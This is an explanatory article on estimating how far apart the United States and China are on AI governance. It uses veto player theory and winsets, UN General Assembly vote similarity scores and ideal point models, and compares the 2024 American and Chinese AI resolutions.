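# Measuring how far apart states are on AI governance

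## What preference distance means for a body with vetoes

Preference distance is the gap, measured on a common scale, between the policies that two governments would each choose if they could decide alone. Researchers cannot observe this gap directly, so they estimate it from how governments vote at the United Nations, which texts they sponsor or sign, and what they write in national strategies. The United States and China are the pair of most interest in artificial intelligence (AI) governance, the rules and institutions through which states try to steer the technology.

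Most development of the most capable AI systems takes place in those two countries, so an international AI agency without either of them would miss much of what it was meant to govern. Neither is likely to join a body in which other states could outvote it on national security, which a veto would prevent.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) included such vetoes in a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. Under the draft, an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, runs the agreement. The Council needs consensus to take any initiative, and either member can overturn a decision of the technical body below it.

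A global AI governance body need not give its members vetoes. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested a body that might include China, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency decides by majority or two-thirds votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note on the scholarship. According to the same note, states readily agree to unanimity rules and then find it hard to do anything under them. How hard it is to act under such rules depends on what the members want.

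### Ideal points, the status quo and the winset

The usual tool for this question is veto player theory, which the political scientist George Tsebelis developed to compare national political systems. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as any person or group whose agreement is needed to change a policy. In an international agency, the veto players are states, and "veto holder" is a plainer name for them.

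In the theory, a state's ideal point is the policy it would choose if it could decide alone, shown as a position on a scale. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if the states don't agree to change it. The winset is the set of policies that every veto holder prefers to the status quo. If the winset is empty, the status quo cannot change.

Tsebelis assumes that each player prefers whichever of two policies lies closer to its ideal point. On a single scale this gives an acceptance rule. State i, with its ideal point at x_i, accepts policy x over status quo q if

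|x − x_i| < |q − x_i|

where the vertical bars stand for distance, whatever its direction.

Take a scale of regulatory strictness from 0 (no rules for AI developers) to 100 (a complete ban), and put the United States at 20 and China at 60. The numbers are invented. With the status quo at 0, the United States is 20 points from its ideal and accepts anything less than 20 points away on either side, so anything between 0 and 40. China is 60 points from its ideal and accepts any rule at all. Both therefore accept anything between 0 and 40. The same arithmetic for other starting points gives:

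| Status quo | United States accepts | China accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 40 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 40 |
| 10 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 100 | 10 to 30 |
| 30 | 10 to 30 | 30 to 90 | nothing |
| 50 | 0 to 50 | 50 to 70 | nothing |
| 80 | 0 to 80 | 40 to 80 | 40 to 80 |

(A state is indifferent to a policy exactly as far from its ideal as the status quo, such as 40 for the United States in the first row, so the ranges stop just short of such points.)

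With the status quo at 30, a stricter rule moves policy away from the United States' ideal point and a laxer one moves it away from China's, so one or the other vetoes any change. The same is true of any status quo from 20 to 60, the range between their ideal points.

Distance matters because it sets the length of the locked stretch, here 40 points out of 100. When the status quo lies outside that stretch, distance can matter little. If the status quo is at 0, moving China from 60 to 90, or down to 25, leaves the range that both states accept at exactly 0 to 40, because the United States sets the limit. If the status quo is at 30, nothing passes with China at 60, but with China at 25 both states accept anything between 20 and 30. Knowing that the United States and China are 40 points apart is therefore not enough to work out what an agency could decide without also knowing where the status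 quo lies on the scale.

Further vetoes may or may not shrink the winset. If a third member at 45 gets a veto, the winset stays the same in every row, because a state between the two outer states also accepts anything they both prefer to the status quo. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". If the third member is at 10 and the status quo is at 0, it accepts only outcomes between 0 and 20, and the winset shrinks by half.

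Tsebelis's real example is the European Union. For years its governments made unanimity the norm in the Council of Ministers, which gave each of them a veto. The Single European Act, signed in 1986 and in effect from 1987, introduced qualified majority voting, and within about five years the governments had passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market. Governments that agree to give up their vetoes presumably already want more done, so the change in voting rule can't be the only cause.

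### Which status quo, and who proposes

"Status quo" here means the default, the outcome that follows when the veto holders fail to agree, and Tsebelis (2002) concedes in *Veto Players* that "default outcome" would be the more exact term. The drafters of a treaty can choose the default. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the number of calculations used to train a model). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a run does not happen if the two disagree. The default is different when the head of the technical body changes a threshold in an emergency, because the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Vetoes can protect a strict rule as well as a lax one. Tsebelis makes the same point about public finance, where many veto players keep deficits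 high in a country used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in a country used to low ones, such as Switzerland.

The status quo can also change without a vote. As Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data make a model trained with a given amount of computation more capable every year. A limit written as a number of operations therefore becomes less strict in effect. A rule at 30 on the strictness scale today might be at 10 some years later, and the two states in the example could then agree on a change they could not agree on before.

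A winset shows which policies could pass, but which one the states adopt depends heavily on who makes the proposal, whom Tsebelis calls the agenda setter. If the status quo is 0 and the agenda setter can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, the United States would propose 20, its preferred policy, while China would propose just under 40.

This reasoning rests on strong assumptions. Ganghof and Schulze, in a German-language account of the theory, say it assumes that actors have full information and care only about getting policy as close as possible to their ideal points. Tsebelis also sets aside cases in which a player gets something specific in return for agreeing. That is a large exclusion for the United States and China, which bargain over tariffs and computer chips at the same time as AI, because a state may accept a rule it dislikes if it gets something it wants on another issue.

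### Several scales under one name

"AI governance" covers at least four questions on which a state can hold quite different views:

- how strict the safety rules for AI developers should be;
- what limits should apply to military use;
- how much help poorer states should get with access to AI, and how much say in its rules;
- how large a role the United Nations should play.

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two leaders were thus close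 on military use, at least in principle, but well apart on general regulation.

Even within safety, governments can be closer on some issues than on others. Two months earlier, China and the US had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A government that rejects regulation can still want such a channel, because it doesn't bind anyone to a particular rule.

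The gap looks wider on the UN's role. The United States sees no need for global controls on AI, whereas China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But a state's view of the UN's role is separate from how strictly it wants AI regulated. The European Union has a binding AI law, yet it objected along with the United States when a UN committee approved a draft on the UN's role in AI in November 2026, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported.

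Access and representation also divide states. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a UN count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives. Of the 193 UN members, 7 had joined all of the initiatives and 118, mostly poorer countries, had joined none. For many of those 118, having a say in the rules may matter more than how strict the rules are.

Averaging the distance between states across issues loses information. If two states are 5 points apart on military use and 65 apart on the UN's role, their average distance of 35 describes neither gap. An agency with authority only over military AI would face only the 5-point gap.

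The number of scales also affects what can pass. With two scales, the policies a state accepts fill a circle centred on its ideal point, with the status quo on the edge. The winset is the area where the veto holders' circles overlap. With two veto holders, the circles fail to overlap only if the status quo lies on the straight line between their ideal points. Otherwise they can agree on some change, although Tsebelis shows that the overlap shrinks as they move apart.

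Suppose the second scale is funding for poorer states' access to AI. Funding now stands at 0, the United States wants 20 and China wants 80. Strictness stands at 30, locked in when taken alone. A package of strictness 35 and funding 15 brings the United States from 22.4 points away from its ideal to 15.8, and China from 85.4 to 69.6. Both accept, and the rule that neither could shift by itself has moved. (The sum treats a point on one scale as worth a point on the other, which real governments need not do.)

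### Preferences, positions and measurements

A government's bargaining position, which is what it tells the other side it wants, may differ from its actual preference because a bluff can win it a better offer. On the earlier single scale, with the status quo at 0 and China making the proposal, Washington's true limit is 40, so China offers just under 40. If Washington can convince Beijing that its ideal point is 15, its limit appears to be 30, and China offers just under 30, which is nearer to what Washington really wants. The bluff could also prevent a deal that suits both states. With the status quo at 17, both would truly accept anything between 17 and 23, but if Washington claimed an ideal point of 15, the winset would look empty and they might give up.

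Outside researchers also have to infer states' preferences from behaviour, because preferences "cannot be directly observed", as Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) write in *Understanding state preferences with text as data*. Revealed preferences are inferred from acts such as votes and signatures, while stated preferences are those a government announces in speeches and strategies. Aid relationships and voting blocs constrain how states vote. Speeches are freer of such pressure, but governments use them to send signals. Baturo and colleagues compare Barack Obama's 2012 address to the General Assembly, which was harshly critical of Iran, with his 2013 address, which was conciliatory while secret talks were under way. American preferences about Iran's nuclear programme may have changed less than the wording did.

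Two standards for judging any such measurement are reliability, the degree to which repeating it gives the same result, and validity, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. If two people separately read China's AI strategy and place it at 60 and 62, their reading is reliable. But if officials wrote the strategy mainly to impress foreign readers, both numbers may be a poor guide to what China would accept in a treaty, and a third reader's score of 61 would not make them more valid.

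When the status quo is near the edge of the locked stretch, a small error in estimating a state's ideal point can lead to a false prediction of deadlock. If the true American ideal point is 20 and the status quo is 15, both states accept anything between 15 and 25. An estimate that puts the United States at 10 would wrongly predict that they can't agree on any change.

### How the General Assembly acts

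Much of the evidence on states' preferences comes from the UN General Assembly. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Neither the United States nor China has a veto there.

Most drafts start in one of six Main Committees, such as the First, which handles disarmament and security, or the Second, which handles economic and financial matters. According to ISHR's *Fact Sheet on the General Assembly*, the committees negotiate from October to December and send their drafts to the plenary (the full Assembly), usually in December. A text can therefore come to a vote twice, once in committee and once in the plenary.

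One state, the main sponsor, normally starts a draft. Other states can co-sponsor it until it is adopted, and the United Nations procedural guide *Action Phase* treats co-sponsorship as a sign of strong support. The sponsors decide which revisions to accept before the draft comes up for action.

The Assembly then either adopts the draft by consensus, meaning without a vote, or votes on it. Any state can end a consensus by asking for a vote. Most questions need a simple majority, but budgetary questions and recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds. Abstentions do not count in either case, so the November 2026 draft on the UN's role in AI could pass its committee by 79 votes to 57 with the support of well under half the membership. The UN publishes how each state voted, including abstentions, when a vote is recorded, but only the totals after a show of hands.

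The Assembly adopts about 80% of its resolutions by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. These include the main American and Chinese AI resolutions of 2024, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Consensus is weaker than unanimity. The United Nations explains that a government with "considerable objections" may still join because most other states want the text, even though it would find it hard to vote yes. It can record its reservations in a short statement, equivalent to an explanation of vote after a vote.

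Votes are also an imperfect measure of what governments prefer. A delegation may force a vote to show how isolated another government is, or to put pressure on it over an unrelated matter. General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so a government can vote for a text there that it would veto as a binding rule in an agency with inspectors.

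## Locating states from all their General Assembly votes

A single General Assembly vote may be a gesture, but there are many votes to compare. Heraty and Kilby, in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, count 7,137 recorded votes between January 1960 and September 2024, or about 110 a year. Political scientists use these records in two ways. Similarity scores measure how often and how closely two states vote alike. Vote scaling estimates an ideal point for each state from the pattern of all the votes. Very few of the votes concern AI, so both methods measure how far apart states are on foreign policy in general.

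### Similarity scores

The simplest score is the share of votes on which two states vote the same way. Its weakness is that a yes against an abstention counts as just as much of a disagreement as a yes against a no. In 1999 Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed a score called S that allows for degrees, and it became the standard measure in the field, according to Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*. Code a no as 1, an abstention as 2 and a yes as 3. Then, over r votes,

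S = 1 − 2 × (sum of |x_v − y_v|) / (r × d_max)

where x_v and y_v are the two states' votes on resolution v, and d_max is the largest possible distance on one vote, here 2. S runs from −1, when the two states take opposite sides every time, to 1, when they always vote the same way. Here are four invented votes:

| Resolution | State A | State B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes (3) | yes (3) | 0 |
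| 2 | yes (3) | yes (3) | 0 |
| 3 | no (1) | yes (3) | 2 |
| 4 | yes (3) | abstains (2) | 1 |

The distances add up to 3 out of a possible 8, so S = 1 − 2 × 3/8 = 0.25, which looks like mild agreement. But each state votes yes three times out of four, and two states with that habit would often match even if they had nothing in common. Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, therefore proposed comparing the disagreement that researchers observe, D_o, with the disagreement they would expect by chance, D_e:

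A = 1 − D_o / D_e

In the example, D_o is 3/8, or 0.375. To get D_e, suppose each state votes yes, votes no and abstains as often as before, but regardless of what the resolutions are about. The probability that State A votes no and State B votes yes is then 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.1875, which counts in full. The probability that State A votes yes and State B abstains is the same, but counts half. The probability that State A votes no and State B abstains is 1/16, which also counts half. D_e is therefore 0.3125, and A = 1 − 0.375/0.3125 = −0.2. The two states disagree slightly more than they would by chance, although S was positive.

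This version of the correction is called Cohen's kappa. A similar measure, Scott's pi, assumes that both states share the average of their voting habits, and is −0.26 here. Häge and Hug show that S is the same formula with D_e fixed at 0.5. That value would be right if, for instance, both states voted yes half the time, no half the time and never abstained, but voting in the Assembly is very different.

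Häge's own test used military alliances instead of votes, but S has the same flaw there. Most pairs of states have no alliance, so two states typically share many non-allies, and S counts each one as agreement. S made Britain's interests during the Cold War look considerably closer to China's than to those of the United States. Kappa and pi put Britain near the United States and France, and mostly gave it negative scores with China and the Soviet Union. For UN votes up to 2022, the collection *Downloadable Dyadic Foreign Policy Similarity Data Sets* now includes kappa, pi and a chance-corrected measure related to S, introduced in 2026. It includes plain S only for alliances.

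A study's result can depend on which score it uses. In 2000 Alberto Alesina and David Dollar reported that countries that voted with the United States received more American aid. Häge and Hug reran the analysis with S and with kappa, each with and without the resolutions adopted by consensus. The effect was statistically significant only with kappa and the consensus resolutions included.

Most scores leave out consensus decisions, which can also distort the results. Häge and Hug constructed two years of artificial data in which the United States and the Soviet Union each cast the same ten votes in both years, but other states' votes turned two of the ten resolutions into consensus decisions in the first year and four in the second. Disagreement between the two powers is 0.40 in both years if those decisions are counted, but rises from 0.50 to 0.67 if they are left out. The actual share of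 resolutions put to a recorded vote varied more than in this example, ranging from roughly 10% to almost 50% between 1945 and 2011.

Leaving consensus decisions out of the data makes the United States look more isolated. *At the United Nations, the United States May Not Be as Isolated*, from IGCC, a research institute of the University of California, points out that voting data give too much weight to issues on which the United States is in the minority and too little to areas of consensus. Häge and Hug correct for the omission by counting every consensus as a yes vote from every state. This can overstate agreement, because a consensus can hide reservations. Häge and Hug reply that governments also cast explicit yes votes under pressure or as part of a bargain, so the difference is one of degree.

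### The ideal point model

Even a well-corrected similarity score describes a pair of states, so if it falls, the score alone doesn't show which of them moved. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) proposed a model that gives each state its own position. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting* (2026) rebuilt that model to place AI systems on the same scale as governments, and describes how it works.

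The model starts from a state's underlying support for a resolution, which no one observes:

z = β_v × θ_i + ε

Here θ_i is the ideal point of state i, and β_v is the discrimination parameter of resolution v, which measures how sharply the resolution separates states at different positions. The last term, ε, is random noise drawn from a bell curve. It covers everything about the vote that the state's general position does not explain.

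Each resolution also has two cutpoints, c_1 and c_2. The state votes no if its support lies below c_1, yes if it lies above c_2, and abstains in between. An abstention is therefore a middling answer, and the two cutpoints can be close together for a resolution on which hardly anyone abstains. The probabilities follow directly:

P(no) = Φ(c_1 − β_v θ_i)

P(abstain) = Φ(c_2 − β_v θ_i) − Φ(c_1 − β_v θ_i)

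P(yes) = 1 − Φ(c_2 − β_v θ_i)

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x. Put State A at 2 and State B at −1, and give two resolutions the same cutpoints, −1 and 0. The first has a discrimination parameter of −1.5, the second of only −0.1. (The minus sign means that support falls as one moves up the scale.) All of these numbers are invented.

| Resolution | State | No | Abstain | Yes |
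|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (β = −1.5) | A, at 2 | 98% | 2% | under 1% |
| Sharp (β = −1.5) | B, at −1 | 1% | 6% | 93% |
| Blunt (β = −0.1) | A, at 2 | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Blunt (β = −0.1) | B, at −1 | 14% | 32% | 54% |

Suppose a third state at an unknown position votes no. On the sharp resolution, that vote is more than 150 times as likely from a state at 2 as from a state at −1. On the blunt one, it is about 1.6 times as likely, so it is almost no evidence of the state's position. S would still give the two votes equal weight.

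A computer estimates the ideal points, discrimination parameters and cutpoints together by looking for the values that best account for all the votes, so nobody specifies in advance which resolutions are sharp. A resolution that splits the membership along the same line as many others gets a discrimination parameter far from zero. If the split is unrelated to how states vote on anything else, the parameter is near zero and the vote hardly affects any state's position.

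Such a scale has no natural direction, since flipping every sign would fit the votes equally well. In the rebuilt version, the starting values put the United States and Britain on the positive side and Russia on the negative side. The final distances between them depend on the votes and on the assumption that a state's position in one session is probably close to its position in the session before. A state's estimated position can still move a long way in a year, but only with a good deal of evidence from its votes.

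Different years are comparable because the Assembly votes on nearly the same texts again and again. The model keeps the discrimination parameter and cutpoints of each repeated resolution fixed, so it treats a state's switch from yes to no on such a text as a change in the state, not in the resolution. The rebuilt version used automated text matching to link 1,360 appearances of recurring resolutions. It estimated 11,947 positions, each for one state in one session, from 863,623 individual votes.

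### What happens when the agenda changes

Suppose three kinds of resolution recur. State A votes no and State B yes on Palestinian rights, both vote yes on disarmament, and A votes yes and B no on criticism of a particular government's human rights record. In the first year, the Assembly votes on two resolutions about Palestinian rights, six about disarmament and two criticizing that government. In the second year, a war breaks out in the Middle East and the numbers become six, two and two, but neither state changes its position on any of the three issues.

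| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on which A and B disagree | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| S | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.25 | −0.43 |

S drops from mild agreement to strong disagreement. Kappa changes less, because State A now votes "no" more often and the disagreement expected by chance rises too. The ideal points should stay roughly where they were, since each state votes on each kind of question as it did before. School examiners use models of the same family to separate how much a pupil knows from how hard the paper was. They estimate the difference in difficulty between two papers from the questions that appear on both.

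The advantage is greatest over long periods. *Who Votes with China, and Who Votes with the U.S. and Europe* (2018) recounts a finding by Bailey and his co-authors that traditional scores make the United States and the Soviet Union look more alike during parts of the Cold War than after it. The two are unlikely to have been more alike during the Cold War.

Häge and Hug are less convinced that repeated resolutions can be used to compare years. The method works only if a single dimension structures the voting, that dimension stays the same from year to year, and a given position leads to the same vote on a repeated text each time. They cite two studies of similar methods in the US Congress which found that such assumptions almost never hold. A similarity score needs no assumption about the number of dimensions, but it cannot show which government moved, which matters a good deal for the United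 States and China in 2025.

### The gap between Washington and Beijing

The July 2025 release of the ideal point estimates covers 1946 to 2024 and is the first to give positions by calendar year instead of by Assembly session. It has one set of estimates based only on votes on whole resolutions, and another that adds votes on paragraphs, amendments and motions. The two correlate at 0.98, so the choice between them makes little difference across the whole membership, though they can still differ for a particular country in a particular year. The set based on more votes should be more precise, but in some years it includes a great many votes on one subject, such as the war in Gaza.

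Erik Voeten, who maintains the estimates, extended them to 2025 in Good Authority's *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (2026). He based this on which governments had changed their vote on a resolution that had also come up the year before. In 2025 the United States switched on 12 resolutions, its most in any year, while 104 countries, including the main American allies, switched on none and most others on one or two. Many of the American switches concerned arms control, development aid and human rights. In Donald Trump's first term, the United States had switched on 4 resolutions in 2018 and 3 in 2019, and the Biden administration reversed 5 of those votes in 2021.

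From 1971, when the People's Republic took China's seat, to 2018, no country voted less like China than the United States did, according to *Who Votes with China, and Who Votes with the U.S. and Europe*. The gap between the two widened further in 2025, mostly because the United States moved. Israel and Argentina followed it most closely, Hungary and Paraguay shifted less in the same direction, and most other countries stayed about where they were.

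Focaldata, a research company, used the same voting record to place every country on a line from the United States at −1 to China at +1, according to how closely the country's votes correlated with theirs. The Guardian took the result as evidence that the world was moving closer to China. Voeten objects that a falling agreement rate does not show which state changed its votes. If the United States switches from yes to no on 12 of a year's 100 votes, its S with every government that kept voting yes falls by 0.24, even though those governments voted as before. Focaldata's line also can't measure the gap between the United States and China, because they are its fixed ends.

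Voeten's article describes the new American position but gives no figure or margin of error for it, and no figure for China's position. A precise American figure would be hard to defend. Voeten writes that the American record is so anomalous that the model tends to push the country "all the way into outer space". The invented sharp resolution above shows why. The chance of voting no on a hundred such resolutions in a row is about 10% for a state at 2, 98% for a state at 3 and practically 100% for a state at 6. A hundred noes are decent evidence against a position of 2, but they hardly distinguish 3 from 6. The estimate is limited largely by the assumption that a state stays close to its previous position, so the direction of the American move is much better established than its size.

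Even if the size were known, the unit would have no intuitive meaning. Only comparisons are meaningful, such as whether the United States is further from China than France is, or further than it was ten years ago.

According to Bailey and colleagues, the scale reflects states' positions toward the "US-led liberal order", and their estimates correlate strongly with measures of liberalism. That reading fits recent US votes poorly. In 2025 the United States voted against resolutions on rural poverty and on a "democratic and equitable international order", and these votes moved it further toward the end of the scale meant to represent support for a liberal order. In practice, that end represents whatever positions the United States takes and few other states share. The 2025 estimate is therefore not evidence that the United States had become more liberal. Voeten describes the shift as Washington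 redefining its position relative to longstanding norms and coalitions.

Some American votes do not fit on the scale. In one of the most striking votes of the year, the United States joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in voting against naming Russia as the aggressor in a resolution about the war in Ukraine. In the model, support for a resolution either rises or falls steadily along the scale. When the two ends vote together against the middle, the model can only treat the resolution as one that barely distinguishes states' positions, so the vote has little effect on where it places them.

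### One dimension or two

The natural remedy would be to add a second dimension. In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, Bailey and Voeten (2018) examined whether the voting record contains a second dimension, which earlier models of this type had not allowed for. They advise researchers studying a specific issue to use estimates tailored to that issue instead of the general scale.

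A general measure of voting similarity can hide disputes between countries, as the case of India shows. *Who Votes with China, and Who Votes with the U.S. and Europe* found India to be the 11th most similar country to China in votes since the Cold War that the State Department had marked as important. Pakistan was also close to China, which makes India and Pakistan look like natural partners. The paper's explanation is that India has historically sided with the Palestinians, and by the State Department's count 18% of Assembly votes concern the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Disputes between two countries over territory or trade rarely come to a vote in the Assembly, so they have little effect on the measure.

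In *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, Gallop and Minhas argue that both S and ideal points discount patterns that involve more than two states at a time. If a bloc votes together out of loyalty, for instance, its members' votes are not separate evidence of what each of them wants.

Which votes are used also affects the estimates, especially for states at the edges. A vote helps most to locate a state when the line between yes and no runs close to that state's position. Most resolutions that reach the plenary have broad support, so the line often separates a small minority from everyone else, and it is hard to tell how far beyond it the minority lies. Votes on amendments in committee yield more precise estimates for countries outside the centre, which makes them particularly valuable for locating the United States. Using both kinds of vote is probably better than using either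 alone, although sponsors may propose a hostile amendment mainly to embarrass its target.

### Absent, mistaken and bought votes

Most analyses drop a state from any vote it misses, treating the absence as accidental. Coggins and Morse (2022), in *Your Silence Speaks Volumes*, found that nearly half of all absences result from the Assembly's own rules. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country that falls two full years behind on its dues loses its vote unless the Assembly grants an exemption. More than 50 countries have lost their vote this way since 1990. The penalty falls mostly on weak states, so the voting record is thinnest for governments whose views are already the hardest to establish.

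Other absences are deliberate. Coggins and Morse call an absence strategic if the state took part in other votes on the same day. When the Assembly condemned Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014, by 100 votes to 11 with 58 abstentions, more than 20 members were absent, including Israel, whose absence angered Washington and pleased Moscow. Coggins and Morse consider this absence more informative about Israel's foreign policy than dozens of ordinary votes, but a standard ideal point model does not use it. Great powers occasionally stay away too, as the United States, the Soviet Union and France did from a 1990 vote that indirectly criticised members of the Antarctic Treaty.

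Delegates also sometimes press the wrong button. On Christmas Eve 2024 the Assembly took 66 decisions in two and a quarter hours, 38 by recorded vote. The United States voted for two paragraphs of a resolution about the effects of nuclear war, each in a separate vote, and afterwards told the Secretariat that it had meant to vote against them. Heraty and Kilby, who describe the session, note that such corrections go into the meeting record but do not change the result. Earlier datasets, including the one behind the 2017 model, sometimes used the original vote and sometimes the corrected one. The July 2025 estimates draw most of their votes from a newer database that records the two separately.

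Errors like these matter little for a country that votes often. In a year of 100 votes, mistaking one no for a yes changes S by 0.02. The same mistake would have a much larger effect on a measure based on a handful of votes.

Traded votes are a more serious problem because they skew in one direction. Heraty and Kilby summarise several studies which found that the United States buys Assembly votes with aid. Since 1983, American law has required the State Department to identify the votes it considers most important, and the aid agency to take countries' records on them into account. On average, countries side with the United States more often on those votes than on others. Heraty and Kilby also cite a study of how China induces governments to move toward its position on repeated resolutions.

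This mostly distorts the measured positions of poorer countries. Neither the United States nor China needs aid from the other, so their votes are a better guide to what they want, at least on resolutions they care about. But the distortion would matter for an AI agency that gave vetoes to a wider group of countries. A country that votes with its donor in the General Assembly may appear to share the donor's preferences, then turn out to want something else once it has a veto to bargain with.

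### Why the general gap is not the gap on AI

A wide gap in general voting would be informative about AI if governments' views on AI followed from their general outlook. One can write that assumption down. Let a state's ideal point on some AI question be

AI_i = a + b × θ_i + u_i

where θ_i is its general ideal point, b is how strongly the general outlook carries over to the question, and u_i is whatever is peculiar to that state on that question. Subtracting China's ideal point from that of the United States gives

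gap on AI = b × (θ_US − θ_China) + (u_US − u_China)

The UN voting record gives only the difference in the first bracket. If b is close to zero, even a large general gap between two governments implies nothing about their gap on AI. If the second bracket is large, governments with very different general outlooks may be close together on an AI question, or the reverse.

The value of b probably differs from one AI question to another. European governments have usually been on the American side of the general scale. The EU's objection to the November 2026 draft on the UN's role in AI fits that pattern, but its binding AI law does not. Military use is different again, since Trump and Xi reached their agreement on human involvement well after the American estimates jumped.

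Another problem is that the estimates use only recorded votes. The main American and Chinese AI resolutions of 2024 passed by consensus, so they had no effect on the estimates. Researchers can recover some of the missing information from lists of sponsors, as *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (2022) does for the Assembly's work as a whole. Recorded votes on AI do count, but they barely change the estimates because the Assembly holds about a hundred other recorded votes a year.

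Ideal points also leave out the status quo. On a single scale, a state is indifferent between the draft and the status quo when it lies exactly halfway between them. Suppose supporters and opponents divide at 40 on a scale of regulatory strictness. The draft might be at 50 and the status quo at 30, or the draft at 80 and the status quo at 0. The votes would divide at the same place in both cases, but the range of rules that the veto holders could accept would be quite different.

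Bailey and Voeten's advice would be to build a separate estimate from votes on AI alone, but there are only a few such votes. Suppose each vote is a simple yes-or-no choice on a resolution as sharp as the one in the earlier example, with its dividing line exactly at a state's true position. A hundred such votes would locate the state with a standard error of about 0.08, on a scale where States A and B are 3 apart. With four votes, the standard error is about 0.42. Even that is the best case, because it assumes the researcher already knows every dividing line and discrimination parameter. In practice, the researcher would have to estimate these from the same few votes as the ideal points.

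## The American and Chinese AI resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted the main American and Chinese AI resolutions of 2024 without a recorded vote, so researchers cannot use votes to estimate how far apart states were on them. They can still use the wording of the two texts and the lists of states that sponsored them. The United States led resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March, and China led resolution 78/311, adopted on 1 July.

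The United States and China each sponsored the other's resolution, and the two texts share a good deal of wording. Journalists still often treated the resolutions as rivals. Bloomberg, in *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024), described the Chinese text as the latest in a "tug of war" between Beijing and Washington.

### Drafting and adoption

The American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, worked from December 2023 to win China's support for the American resolution, according to Axios' *Scoop*. American diplomats told Axios that they had accepted comments and small changes from 120 countries. Developing countries asked for language on AI's threat to jobs, and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the resulting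 resolution, has a clause on labour markets and another on "digital infrastructure connectivity", but does not use the words "electricity" or "broadband".

The draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors. By adoption it had 123, counting only once the three countries that appear on both the first list and the list of late additions. China was one of the late additions.

The record of the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024) shows how adoption by consensus works. The Assembly had spent most of the morning marking the International Day for the Elimination of Racial Discrimination. Thomas-Greenfield then introduced the draft, an official read out the new sponsors, and the president asked whether he could take it that the Assembly wished to adopt the text. Nobody objected, so the Assembly adopted it.

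Mexico, which was not a sponsor, then tried to explain its position. The president refused because the Assembly had moved on to another item. Mexico's delegate replied that she had asked for the floor in time, but the record does not include Mexico's view of the text. Afterwards Thomas-Greenfield said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", a remark quoted in *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note for international lawyers.

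China held bilateral talks and four rounds of consultations on its own draft, according to *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The article quotes China's ambassador, Fu Cong, as saying that China had taken on board the "reasonable views and suggestions" of other members, but it does not list any edits.

Some of the final wording looks like a concession to the United States. In March Thomas-Greenfield had told the Assembly that her government understood technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" to mean voluntary transfer. The Chinese text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), uses the same phrase. It also describes joint research laboratories and cooperation frameworks as voluntary, and includes respect for intellectual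 property rights. China may have put this wording in its first draft to avoid a dispute, so it is only weak evidence of what either side gave up.

Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists 28 sponsors of the 25 June draft, not including the United States. Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* reports that the resolution had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States, when it was adopted six days later.

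### The two texts compared

The Chinese text is about capacity building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to develop and use AI. The American text covers this among many other subjects.

| Subject | American text (78/265) | Chinese text (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 17 measures that states should promote, including risk testing before deployment, incident reporting and, where feasible, watermarks | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy"; states should weigh benefits and risks when scaling up tools such as open-source AI |
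| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Human rights "must be respected" |
| Capacity building | Seven kinds of help for developing countries | Most of the text, including training centres, joint laboratories and a report by the Secretary-General |
| Business environment | More collaboration needed to promote a fair and non-discriminatory one | The international community should provide one |
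| Military use | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |
| The UN's role | It "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe AI | "Important" in AI capacity building, "central and coordinating" in development cooperation |

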